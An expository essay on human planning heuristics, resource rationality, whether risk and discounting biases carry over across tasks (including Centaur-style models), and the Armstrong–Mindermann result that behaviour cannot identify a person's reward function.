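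The argument for such tools starts from the fact that perfect planning, which maximises expected reward, requires a person to know every option, consequence and probability. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought his own theory applied only to "small worlds" where all of this is available, such as lotteries, and that applying it to planning a picnic would be ridiculous. Outside small worlds, a method that relies on many uncertain estimates can do worse than one that ignores them. *Embodied Heuristics* mentions the rule of dividing money equally among all available investments, which in some tests has outperformed a Nobel Prize-winning method for calculating the best mix.

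But dividing by the number of options is a rule people could use in many kinds of task. The best-known human example of a rule tied to one kind of task is the *gaze heuristic* for catching a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder watches the ball while running and adjusts their speed to keep the upward angle of their gaze steady.

This works because the tangent of the angle equals the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. At 45 degrees, for example, the two are equal, so a ball 2 metres up is 2 metres away. As long as the angle stays the same, the distance shrinks to zero along with the height, and the ball comes down where the fielder is. The fielder doesn't have to estimate speed, spin, wind or the landing place.

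A fielder who followed the rule literally, though, would run strangely. Suppose the ball is at its highest point, 11.25 metres up, and moving towards the fielder at 5 metres per second. The fielder sees it at 45 degrees. The ball will land 1.5 seconds later, 3.75 metres in front of them. To keep the angle at 45 degrees, they would have to back away by 1.25 metres and then run forwards faster and faster, reaching 10 metres per second at the end, about the average speed of a world-class 100-metre sprint.

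More careful versions of the rule let the angle rise. McLeod and Dienes (1996) describe a result that Chapman published in 1968. If a ball flies in a parabola for a total time $T$, with horizontal speed $v$, then at time $t$ its height is $\tfrac{g}{2}t(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing place is $v(T-t)$. Someone standing at the landing place therefore sees

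$$\tan\alpha = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

which rises at a constant rate. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front of them, and if it speeds up, the ball will go over their head. A fielder who starts in the wrong place and runs at whatever constant speed keeps the rise steady will arrive together with the ball.

McLeod and Dienes question how relevant the derivation is to real catching, since it assumes the ball follows a parabola and air slows a real ball. In McLeod, Reed and Dienes's *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, the fielder follows a looser rule, which is to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate while separately controlling how fast they turn sideways to follow the ball.

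### Why planning depth and discounting do not produce the gaze heuristic

To see whether a general planner with the right settings could do the same thing, suppose a fielder knows exactly how the ball will fly, wants to catch it, and dislikes running hard. The ball travels 15 metres in 3 seconds, and the fielder starts 6 metres from where it will land. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) reproduces in simulation an experiment with roughly these distances.

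A fielder who plans one second ahead doesn't foresee the catch for the first two seconds, so they stand still and then have to cover 6 metres in the last second. A fielder who plans three seconds ahead immediately works out where the ball will land and jogs there at 2 metres per second. The discount rate matters less because every successful catch comes at the same moment, so discounting affects only whether the catch is worth the effort and how long the fielder puts the effort off.

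The constant-angle rule can make a fielder back away from a ball that will land in front of them. This planner would not do so at any combination of depth and discounting, because backing away takes effort and makes the catch no more likely. An observer who could adjust only those two settings would have to explain the movement as a preference for running backwards.

Chapman's version is harder to distinguish from planning. Without air resistance, it would produce the same steady jog at 2 metres per second as the long-range planner. But the long-range planner could close their eyes after the first moment and still arrive on time, whereas someone following the rule has to keep watching the ball to know how fast to run.

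All of this assumes that the planner knows how the ball will fly. Belousov and colleagues drop that assumption. Their simulated catcher sees the ball clearly only near the centre of its field of view, reacts with a delay, runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and has an imprecise model of the ball's flight. At every step, it chooses the sequence of movements that best balances catching the ball against effort and uncertainty, makes the first movement, and plans again.

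At the distances above, this planner behaves as if it followed a gaze rule, although it contains none. The tangent of its gaze angle rises at a steady rate, and the ball's compass direction stays constant to within 5 degrees. The simulation reproduces four different catching heuristics from the literature about as precisely as people did in the original experiments, even with all distances doubled. This happens because predictions from a noisy model soon become guesses, so the planner does better if it keeps watching the ball and correcting.

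So the gaze heuristic is not decisive evidence against a general planner, as long as the planner allows for its own uncertainty. But it isn't decisive evidence for one either, because a child who has learned the gaze rule would run in much the same way as the simulated catcher. The simulated catcher solves a difficult optimisation problem many times while the ball is in the air, and nobody has shown that fielders do this. Belousov and colleagues also had to add by hand a penalty for uncertainty at each step.

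Fast balls could help test whether people use a general planner or separate heuristics. If a ball is too fast to reach while running sideways or backwards, the simulated catcher turns away from it, runs, and looks again later. The gaze heuristics fail here because they need continuous sight of the ball. Belousov and colleagues compare this behaviour to how people catch long passes in American football. A player who turns their back on the ball must have some idea of where it is going, but a supporter of the toolbox view could reply that the player has switched to another heuristic.

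### One planner that economises on thinking

That reply points to a weakness of the toolbox. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. They also argue that using a different heuristic for every situation would take too much mental effort, partly because people would have to work out which one to use.

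Their alternative, *resource rationality*, is the idea that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. Out of all the procedures $h$ that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big(\, E[\text{utility of the result}] - E[\text{cost of thinking}] \,\big)$$

Thinking takes time and attention that a person could spend on something else. For example, someone who wants to win at least 5 dollars and has seven gambles to choose from might take the second one because all its payoffs are above 5 dollars, without looking at the other five. They may miss a better gamble, but they save the time and attention needed to check.

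A planner of this kind behaves differently in different tasks even if the planner itself doesn't change. Suppose a person can stay with a familiar option worth 0 or switch to an unfamiliar one that is equally likely to be worth $+x$ or $-x$. Without investigating, they gain 0 on average whichever option they choose. If they investigate first, they switch only if the unfamiliar option turns out to be worth $+x$, so they gain $x/2$ on average. Investigating takes effort equivalent to 2 points, so they should investigate whenever $x$ is more than 4.

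| Task | $x$ | Average gain from investigating | Cost | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a flat | 10 | 5 | 2 | Investigates |
| Choosing a jam | 2 | 1 | 2 | Doesn't investigate |

The person uses the same planner in both tasks and finds thinking equally effortful in each. But an observer who fitted a planning depth to each task separately would find that the person plans further ahead as a tenant than as a shopper, and might conclude that they have two heuristics. Different behaviour in different tasks is therefore not enough to show that people have separate heuristics. The example also shows that how much a person thinks depends on what they want, since someone who cared five times as much about jam would investigate that too.

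*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes how Callaway and colleagues applied this approach to planning in 2022. They treat planning itself as a series of decisions, in which the person repeatedly chooses either what to think about next or to stop thinking and act. A step of thought may be worthwhile only because of the further steps it makes possible.

To see these steps, Callaway and colleagues had people plan by clicking a mouse. In their first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three moves across a web where each place hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on places to reveal the points there, starting from the spider and working outwards, but each click made them wait three seconds. The ideal planner in this task mostly keeps exploring whichever path looks best so far, and stops once one path is clearly ahead.

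People did much the same. About 81.5% of their clicks were on a path that currently looked best, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking.

The next experiment, with 298 people, varied where large gains and losses could appear on four separate paths of five places each. They could appear only at the start of a path for one group, only at the end for another, and anywhere for the third. Each arrangement calls for a different way of searching. People should check the beginning of every path when the large amounts are at the start, and follow one path all the way before trying another when they are at the end. Each group searched in the way that suited its task, as a single cost-sensitive planner predicts.

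In a third experiment, 291 people could click on any place at any time. When the large amounts were at the far end, people tended to look there first and work backwards. When gains and losses were the same size everywhere, a place one step from the spider was exactly as informative as a place two steps away, but people still strongly preferred to start with the nearer one. In 92.4% of cases they clicked on a place whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the ideal planner. The costs of the task don't explain this habit, though it did little harm in the experiment. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people bring it from everyday life, where it is often impossible to know which places are reachable without first imagining the way there.

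A fourth experiment replaced the spider with a road trip, in which 93 people looked up hotel prices by typing in city names. Across the four experiments, the cost-sensitive planner predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of older heuristics in seven of the eight environments, once the preference for searching forwards was added for environments where people could search in any order.

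These results are good evidence that one principle can predict several very different-looking strategies, but weaker evidence that one person uses one planner, because each participant saw only one of the environments. Callaway and colleagues also fitted the penalty for looking ahead separately for each participant, so they did not learn whether someone with a low penalty in the spider task would also have a low one when planning a road trip. Participants had some practice in their environment and could have learned a simple rule for it. The results of each click also stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to hold the plan in memory.

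Researchers might even be able to infer the cost of thinking from behaviour. *Measuring the Cost of Planning with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts from plans that seem irrational and uses IRL to estimate how each person experiences the costs and benefits of thinking. One estimate per person may be enough if that cost is the same in every task, but if it varies, the result is a planner whose settings change from task to task.

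*Embodied Heuristics* objects to this approach. It argues that Herbert Simon, who coined the term bounded rationality, did not mean optimisation under constraints, and that finding the best compromise between accuracy and effort can be harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't have to work out this compromise on the spot. Evolution, childhood development and practice have already produced good procedures for most decisions, which are often simple heuristics. They add that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

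Although they use different terms, both camps expect people to use simple rules that suit their environment. They disagree about whether calculating a rule's benefits and drawbacks can predict which rule someone will use. An observer needs that prediction when the person moves on to an unfamiliar task.

### Choosing among heuristics

The chooser is a compromise. People have several heuristics, but use one general procedure to select among them. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, define the value of using a strategy $s$ on a problem as

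$$\text{VOC}(s, \text{problem}) = E[\,U(s(\text{problem})) - \text{cost}(s, \text{problem})\,]$$

where $s(\text{problem})$ is the action that the strategy recommends, $U$ is how good that action turns out to be, and the cost is mainly the time the strategy takes. VOC is short for value of computation.

Working this out exactly for each strategy would take a person longer than using the one they chose. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, people instead learn from experience how a few visible features of a problem affect each strategy's success and speed. Adding up these effects takes almost no time and also works for problems they have never seen.

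To test this, researchers taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. *Cocktail sort* sweeps back and forth through the list swapping neighbours, and is quick when the list is short or nearly in order. *Merge sort* combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and is better for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. After practising on 11 lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would later have to carry out one of these choices, picked at random.

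Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse, compared with the 70.5% the model predicted. Rival models in which people learn only which strategy works best on average did not predict this pattern.

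The longest new list had 64 numbers, twice as many as any practice list, so people were not just repeating what had worked on the same list before. That is hard to explain if each kind of problem has a separate heuristic. However, the experimenters taught people exactly two strategies and asked them to choose between them. In everyday life, an observer isn't told which strategies a person knows, and with enough strategies and features, a model that chooses among strategies could explain almost any behaviour.

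People also switch strategies without being told to. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 1988 experiment by Payne and colleagues in which participants chose between gambles and had to click on each payoff to see it. Participants focused more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds to choose, and also when that outcome was much more likely than the others.

This experiment fills part of the gap left by the spider task, because the same people faced all the kinds of choice, mixed in random order. They adjusted from one choice to the next without feedback, which a fixed habit for choosing between gambles would not explain. But the result could reflect either people switching between a quick and a thorough heuristic or a single planner that looks at less information when time is short.

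### What experience leaves behind

Sometimes a person's history in one domain changes how they plan, even though they have no separate procedure for that domain. For example, drivers from North Dakota have learned to look out for ice, while those from southern California have learned to ignore it. Banerjee and colleagues used this example only as an illustration and tested the idea on simulated drivers.

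In their model, both drivers have the same planner, and the probability that a driver plans with construal $C$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{\,\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}$$

Here VOR is the value of the construal, as in value-guided construal, and $H_\lambda$ is the term added by experience. For ice, $H_\lambda$ is a weight $\lambda_{\text{ice}}$ multiplied by the number of visible ice patches that the driver keeps in mind.

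Suppose keeping a patch of ice in mind is worth 2 points to a driver. A driver with no learned bias keeps it in mind 88% of the time. A bias weight of +3, as a North Dakotan might have, raises this to over 99%, and a weight of −3 lowers it to 27%. These drivers may want the same things and differ only in this weight, so the ice bias is an example of one general planner with different settings.

An observer still can't treat the bias as a preference for ice. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, then tried to reproduce the driving with standard IRL. They gave the IRL model the correct rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and fitted the noise, the share of random actions, the discount rate and a bonus for driving over ice between traffic cones. The original driver crossed two such patches about equally often, but the best-fitting model mostly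 crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

A learned weight and a rigid rule to ignore ice would lead to different behavior when the stakes change. If keeping the ice in mind became worth 10 points instead of 2, the driver with a weight of −3 would notice it over 99% of the time, while a driver with a rigid rule would still miss it. The pruning described earlier looks more like a rigid rule, since volunteers pruned just as much when it cost them money.

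### Observations that would separate the positions

People's final choices are rarely enough to tell these positions apart. The first spider task had only eight possible routes, but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. Callaway and colleagues recorded the clicks because many ways of planning lead to the same route. Even clicks show only which information a person looked at, not how they used it.

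A more direct test would follow the same people through several kinds of task. Researchers would fit a planner to each person in one task and use it, without adjustment, to predict what that person does in the others. If the predictions were accurate, that would favour a general planner. If they failed until the researchers re-estimated a few numbers, such as the penalty for thinking or the weight on ice, that would favour one planner with varying settings. If no common form worked even after re-estimation, people probably have separate heuristics. The tasks would need to differ in what is at stake, since otherwise the researchers might mistake sensibly saving effort for a change of planner.

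Researchers need finer measurements to tell whether a person chooses between separate methods or adjusts the settings of one planner. If they slowly reduced the time available, a person adjusting one planner might look at slightly less information each time, while a person choosing between methods would at some point switch from the thorough method to the quick one. Researchers would have to look for this switch in each person's data, because averaging people who switch at different points produces a smooth curve.

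The existing experiments count most clearly against the views that people plan to one fixed depth in every task or use completely separate heuristics for each. The puzzle solvers looked further ahead when the puzzle required it, and people clicked differently in differently arranged webs, which doesn't fit a fixed depth. Completely separate heuristics don't fit the people who chose well for lists longer than any they had practised on. It is still unclear whether people adjust one planner or choose among several. For an observer, the difference may matter less than it seems, because either way they need to know how a person's planning changes with the task before they can use what they learned in one task to infer what the person wants in another.

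## Does a person's bias carry over from one task to another?

Researchers can test whether a bias carries over by giving the same people several tasks and checking whether those who show it most strongly in one also show it most strongly in the others. Psychologists have done this mainly for attitudes to risk and delay. A taste for risk may be part of what someone wants rather than a bias. Even so, if a person is bold in one task and cautious in the next, a model fitted to the first task will be wrong about the second, whether it represents the boldness in the reward function or the planner.

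### Risk-taking

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) collected 39 measures of risk-taking from 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin. Of these, 22 came from questionnaires about people's attitudes, 8 from reports of real activities such as smoking and gambling, and 9 from behaviour in tasks, most played for money. In one task, participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. In others, they turned over cards or chose between lotteries.

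After adjusting for age, sex and study centre, Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the behavioural measures. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who takes more risks than most people in one task has a 52.5% chance of doing so in another, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated. The researchers also ranked participants on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks. The averages were spread almost exactly as they would be if the ranks were random.

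The questionnaires correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.20 on average. They also predicted real activities better than the tasks did (0.13 against 0.03). From all 39 measures, Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference, which accounted for much of the variation in several questionnaires and reports of activities but for almost none in the tasks. When 109 participants repeated everything six months later, the factor was stable, correlating with its earlier value at 0.85, compared with an average of 0.46 for the behavioural measures. So people do seem to have a general attitude to risk, but an observer would have learned more about it by asking them than by watching them do the tasks, which is a problem for a method that relies on observation.

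### What a low correlation can mean

A person's bias may differ between the tasks, or the tasks may measure it badly. A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it by testing the same people twice and correlating their scores.

Suppose people's true biases have a variance of 1 in each of two tasks, and each task adds independent noise that also has a variance of 1. Half the variation in the scores is then real, so both measures have a reliability of 0.5. If the true biases correlate at 0.8, the noise leaves their covariance at 0.8 but raises the standard deviation of each score from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. The observed correlation is therefore $0.8/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.4$. In general,

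$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Applied backwards to the averages from Frey and colleagues, this gives a true correlation of about 0.08/0.46 ≈ 0.17. The retest sample was small, and the average reliability could plausibly be as low as 0.29, but even then the true correlation would be only about 0.28. If anything, the correction is too generous. A six-month retest counts real changes in a person as noise, whereas the participants did all the tasks on the same day. Frey and colleagues also corrected each pair of measures separately. The correlations rose substantially, but the gap between behavioural tasks and the other measures remained. (Some corrected values were badly inflated, because dividing by a very low reliability can turn a small accident into a large correlation.)

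Behavioural tasks often have low reliability. For *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) gave 150 people 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires on self-regulation, the ability to act in line with long-term goals, and repeated them after an average of 115 days. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, which uses the same data, reports an average reliability of 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and also finds that behavioural measures are considerably less stable than self-reports.

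Better statistics can remove some of the noise. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* re-examines a set of tasks that test people's ability to stick to a goal despite distractions. The tasks were unreliable by conventional calculations, but almost all of them had good to excellent reliability under a model that estimated everyone's performance together and separated the noise in single trials from lasting differences between people. Correlations between different conditions of the same task generally rose too, but correlations between different tasks stayed low. If noise alone had been hiding a shared trait, we would expect the correlations between tasks to be higher.

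Even a real difference in measured risk-taking need not mean that the person plans differently. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that cognitive ability had no correlation with risk-taking on average in behavioural tasks, but that the correlation varied widely between tasks depending on how the choices were laid out. Random choice could produce such a pattern. A person who often picks at random will look bold in a task where four of the five options are risky and cautious in one where four are safe, even though their planning is equally noisy in both.

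Correlations between tasks also don't show whether a bias that everyone shares to about the same degree carries over. The volunteers of Huys and colleagues weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. Suppose everyone does so, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between people. A task that measures this factor with an error of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. Two such tasks would correlate at 0.1 even if each person's true factor were the same in both. Yet an observer who assumed 1.4 for everyone would be nearly right every time. The low correlations in these experiments are therefore a reason not to carry over a person's difference from the average, but they don't show that the average bias fails to carry over.

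### Discounting future rewards

People's discount rates are among the more stable things that behavioural tasks measure. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites a study by Kirby and colleagues in which discount rates had a reliability of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. In *EMOTICOM*, a set of tests of emotion, motivation and impulsivity, discounting had a reliability of 0.70. Measures of how fast people learn from wins and from losses in the same set of tests had reliabilities of 0.15 and −0.27, which are too low to be useful for describing an individual.

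Discount rates also agree across different ways of measuring them. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* compares a standard questionnaire with two new mobile phone measures, one in which people select times and one in which they select amounts of money. Among 97 people, correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 in the first phase of the study and from 0.41 to 0.72 in the second. Noise alone would keep the correlations well below 1, so the measures probably capture much the same thing.

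But all three are versions of one task, in which people weigh a delay against a reward, so their agreement isn't evidence that a person who is impatient about money will also give in to temptation at a doughnut shop.

### Centaur and the shortcut dispute

Researchers can also train a language model on people's choices and check how well it predicts new ones, instead of measuring one trait at a time. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Given a written description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice, often better than models that psychologists had designed for that experiment.

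Critics soon questioned whether this accuracy reflected how people think. Human behaviour in experiments is often repetitive, so a model could do well by continuing the pattern of earlier choices without using any information about the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe two such critiques, each covering four experiments. Xie and Zhu reported that the model kept most of its accuracy when they gave it only past choices, and Liu and Ding reported that it stayed accurate when they removed the instructions.

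Oh and Gobet extended these tests to eight smaller models they had trained on the same data. In 27 experiments, they removed the information in steps and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained.

| What the model received | Advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with details of the task and results replaced by words like "some points" | −12% |
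| Past choices alone | −26% |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had said. Xie and Zhu's result also held for the two of their experiments in the new set, but not on average across all 27. So in most experiments the models do use what participants saw and what happened to them.

The negative figures suggest that the experiment probably overstates how much the models depend on the missing details. A model that merely lacked information should fall to chance, not below it. The altered text looked unlike anything in the training data, so it may also have misled the models. Oh and Gobet also did not run this test on the original Centaur. They think such models estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given experiment and don't explain how people choose.

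Neither side's results directly show whether a bias carries over. Each person in Psych-101 appears in only one experiment, so a model trained on it has no examples of how a person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another.

### Predicting the same person in a new task

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing data from 601 people. They divided twelve tasks into four categories, and each person did all three tasks in two of the categories. *Bandit* tasks require people to learn which options pay best by trying them. *Tradeoff* tasks involve lotteries, delayed payments, and a card game in which players decide when to stop. *Structure* tasks include learning to classify shapes, and *social* tasks include sharing money with strangers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101 to make their own version of Centaur,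 then trained it on the new data to make Cross-Centaur, which predicts a person's choices in one task from their record in another.

In every task category, Cross-Centaur made better predictions about people it had not trained on than the comparison version of Centaur did, even when the earlier task came from a different category. This isn't enough to show that personal traits carry over, because Cross-Centaur had also trained on other people doing the same tasks. Its advantage may come from having learned what people in general do in those tasks.

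A stricter baseline replaces the person's record with a stranger's record from the same earlier task. Any advantage of the real record must then come from information specific to that person. The table gives this advantage as the reduction in the model's average prediction error, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. A reduction of 0.075 means the model gave the person's actual choices about 8% more probability on average.

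| Category of the task to predict | Record from the same task | Record from another task in the category | Record from another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Tradeoff | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

A person's earlier record from the same category helped the model noticeably for tradeoff tasks, somewhat for social and bandit tasks, and hardly at all for structure tasks. A record from another category barely helped, and for bandit tasks the model did slightly better without one.

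These figures may understate how much carries over. The model also received each choice in the new task before predicting the next one, and this more direct evidence soon left less for the earlier task to add. Asano and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by using Cross-Centaur's internal activity from before it had received any choices in the new task. From that activity, they tried to predict whether a person would score above or below the median on a trait such as risk-taking. For tradeoff tasks, the predictions were correct 75% of the time when the record came from another tradeoff task, but only 48% of the time when it came from another category, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

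The 75% is surprisingly high. If scores follow a bell curve, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7, whereas Frey and colleagues found almost no agreement between lotteries, card games and other risk tasks. A language model may learn more from a full record of choices than a single score captures. But the test group was probably only about 60 people, a fifth of those who did the tradeoff tasks, so a larger sample is needed to show that the difference is real.

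Cross-Centaur had a smaller advantage over Centaur on unfamiliar tasks. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the training on their new data, Cross-Centaur still beat Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, but usually by less than 0.01.

### How people play as well as how they score

A full record may help because people can reach the same result in different ways. Kasumba, Barbour and Ho (2026), in *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces*, tested this on players of PowerWash Simulator, a video game about cleaning with a pressure washer. They used the order in which players cleaned objects in two early levels, a garden and a bungalow, to predict how the same players would move around a later level, a fire station. Some players finish one area before starting the next, and others keep switching between areas.

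The researchers scored 2,187 players on this habit, left out the middle 30%, and had their model sort the rest into the two types. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information from the first 60 minutes of play | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summaries such as the amount cleaned and the speed | 53.0% |
| Order of cleaning in the better of the two levels | 62.9% |
| Order of cleaning in both levels | 65.3% |

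The order of actions revealed something about the player, but summaries of progress were nearly useless. The benefit of combining two levels is less certain, because accuracy varied by more than 4 percentage points between splits of the data. Another hour of play barely improved accuracy.

For players at opposite ends of the scale, 65% is modest, about what one would expect if the predicted and actual styles correlated at 0.35. All three levels belong to one game with the same tools and goal, so this tests whether a habit carries over between variations of one task. The sample was also limited to persistent players, since only about a third of those in the original data had finished all three levels.

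### How much of a measured bias to carry over

An observer doesn't have to choose between assuming that a bias is the same everywhere and ignoring it. If bias scores in two tasks have the same spread and correlate at $r$, the best linear guess for a person in the new task is

$$\text{average in the new task} + r \times \text{the person's deviation from average in the old task}$$

This reduces the typical error, compared with assuming that everyone is average, by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

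| From one task to another | Correlation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Between ways of measuring discounting | 0.66 | 25% |
| Between levels of one video game | about 0.35 | 6% |
| Between different risk-taking tasks | 0.08 | 0.3% |

The observer can reasonably assume that a good part of a person's bias, though far from all of it, carries over between variations of one task. For related tasks, the observer would have to measure the correlation first, because tasks that look alike may share a lot of bias, like the tradeoff tasks, or very little, like the structure tasks. For unrelated tasks, the observer should start from the average bias in the new task and mostly ignore how the person behaved in the old one. The observer has to estimate that average from people whose goals in the new task are known, because otherwise it would be a guess.

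Most of this evidence concerns risk, delay and habits of play. Much less of it concerns whether planning depth, pruning or inattention to certain objects carries over. Kim and colleagues estimated how far ahead people looked in two simulations, one of crossing a road on foot and one of overtaking on a motorway. But 52 people did the crossing and a different 47 did the driving, so the results can't show whether someone who looks far ahead on foot also does so at the wheel.

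## Can behaviour alone tell a bias from an unusual preference?

A gambler watches a fair coin land heads three times, then chooses between two bets on the next flip. One pays 120 dollars for heads and 90 for tails, and the other pays 85 for heads and 120 for tails. The gambler takes the second bet, although it is worth 102.50 dollars on average and the first is worth 105. After three tails, they take a bet that favours heads even when it is worth less on average. If they haven't seen any flips, they choose the bet that is worth more.

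Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, use this example to introduce the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Someone who wants money and thinks tails has more than a 54% chance would bet this way, but so would someone who knows the odds and likes betting on a change.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin call a taste of this kind "wacky" and show why it matters which explanation is right. Suppose that after six heads the gambler asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. If the gambler believes tails is due, they presumably like blueberries more, but if they just have odd tastes about coins, an observer can't conclude anything about berries.

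The bets fit both explanations equally well, though almost everyone would choose the fallacy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing more behaviour could not distinguish the two explanations either.

### Every reward function fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the task and the person's complete policy, and so can already predict every action. The observer only has to split the policy $\pi$ into a planner $D$ and a reward function $r$. With the task held fixed, a pair $(D, r)$ is *compatible* with the behaviour if $D(r) = \pi$.

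The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. To prove it, take the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

Weighing explanations by probability doesn't avoid the problem. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners,

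$$P(\pi \mid r) = \sum_{D} P(\pi \mid D, r)\,P(D)$$

and the observer has to bring $P(D)$, the prior probability of each planner, from somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

This ignorance can lead a machine that acts on the person's behalf to choose badly. Its *regret* is how much less reward it gets, by the person's real reward function, than the best policy would have. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it presses a button worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it knows nothing about the rewards, it can do no better than toss a coin, which keeps its expected regret to at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017): for any policy the machine follows, there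 is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

### Three degenerate explanations

Most compatible pairs are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three that are especially easy to build, which they call degenerate:

- An *indifferent* planner produces the person's behaviour whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
- A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does in each state and 0 for everything else.
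- An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

The gambler example is a small test with two states, "after three heads" and "after three tails". In each state, the gambler can bet on heads or tails.

| Explanation | Rewards after three heads (bet heads, bet tails) | Rewards after three tails (bet heads, bet tails) | How the planner chooses |
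|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | 105, 102.5 | 102.5, 105 | Highest average payout, judged by the wrong odds |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Against the streak, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward |

In every row, the gambler bets on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. In the row for the fallacy, if the gambler thinks a streak has a 55% chance of ending, the bet against it seems to be worth 104.25 and the other bet 103.50, so the gambler bets against it.

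The explanations in the rows all fit the gambler's behaviour, but they imply different ways to help. A machine that accepts the fallacy would move the gambler to the better bet. One that accepts the indifferent planner would have no reason to do anything, and one that accepts the greedy planner would leave the gambler alone. One that accepts the anti-greedy planner would reverse everything the gambler does. This happens to make money here, because the gambler is wrong in both states, but the machine would also reverse the gambler's sensible choices.

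The anti-greedy pair is the greedy one with both parts negated, and the same trick works on any pair. Define $-D$ as the planner that does with $r$ what $D$ does with $-r$. Then

$$(-D)(-r) = D(r) = \pi$$

Applied to the fallacy, this gives a gambler who wants to lose money but always takes the bet on which they expect to lose the least.

### Why more observations do not help

Watching a perfect planner in more tasks can narrow down its reward function. But when the planner is unknown, we can make both the indifferent and greedy planners fit each new observation by adding an entry to the table the indifferent planner returns and another 1 to the greedy planner's reward function.

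Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may be in love with her opponent and expect to lose to him. Experience suggests that her friends could find out which by seeing how she responds to his flirting, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that such evidence helps only because her friends already assume a great deal about how people work. An agent could want love and still act exactly like one that wants money in every situation, though it wouldn't be recognisably human.

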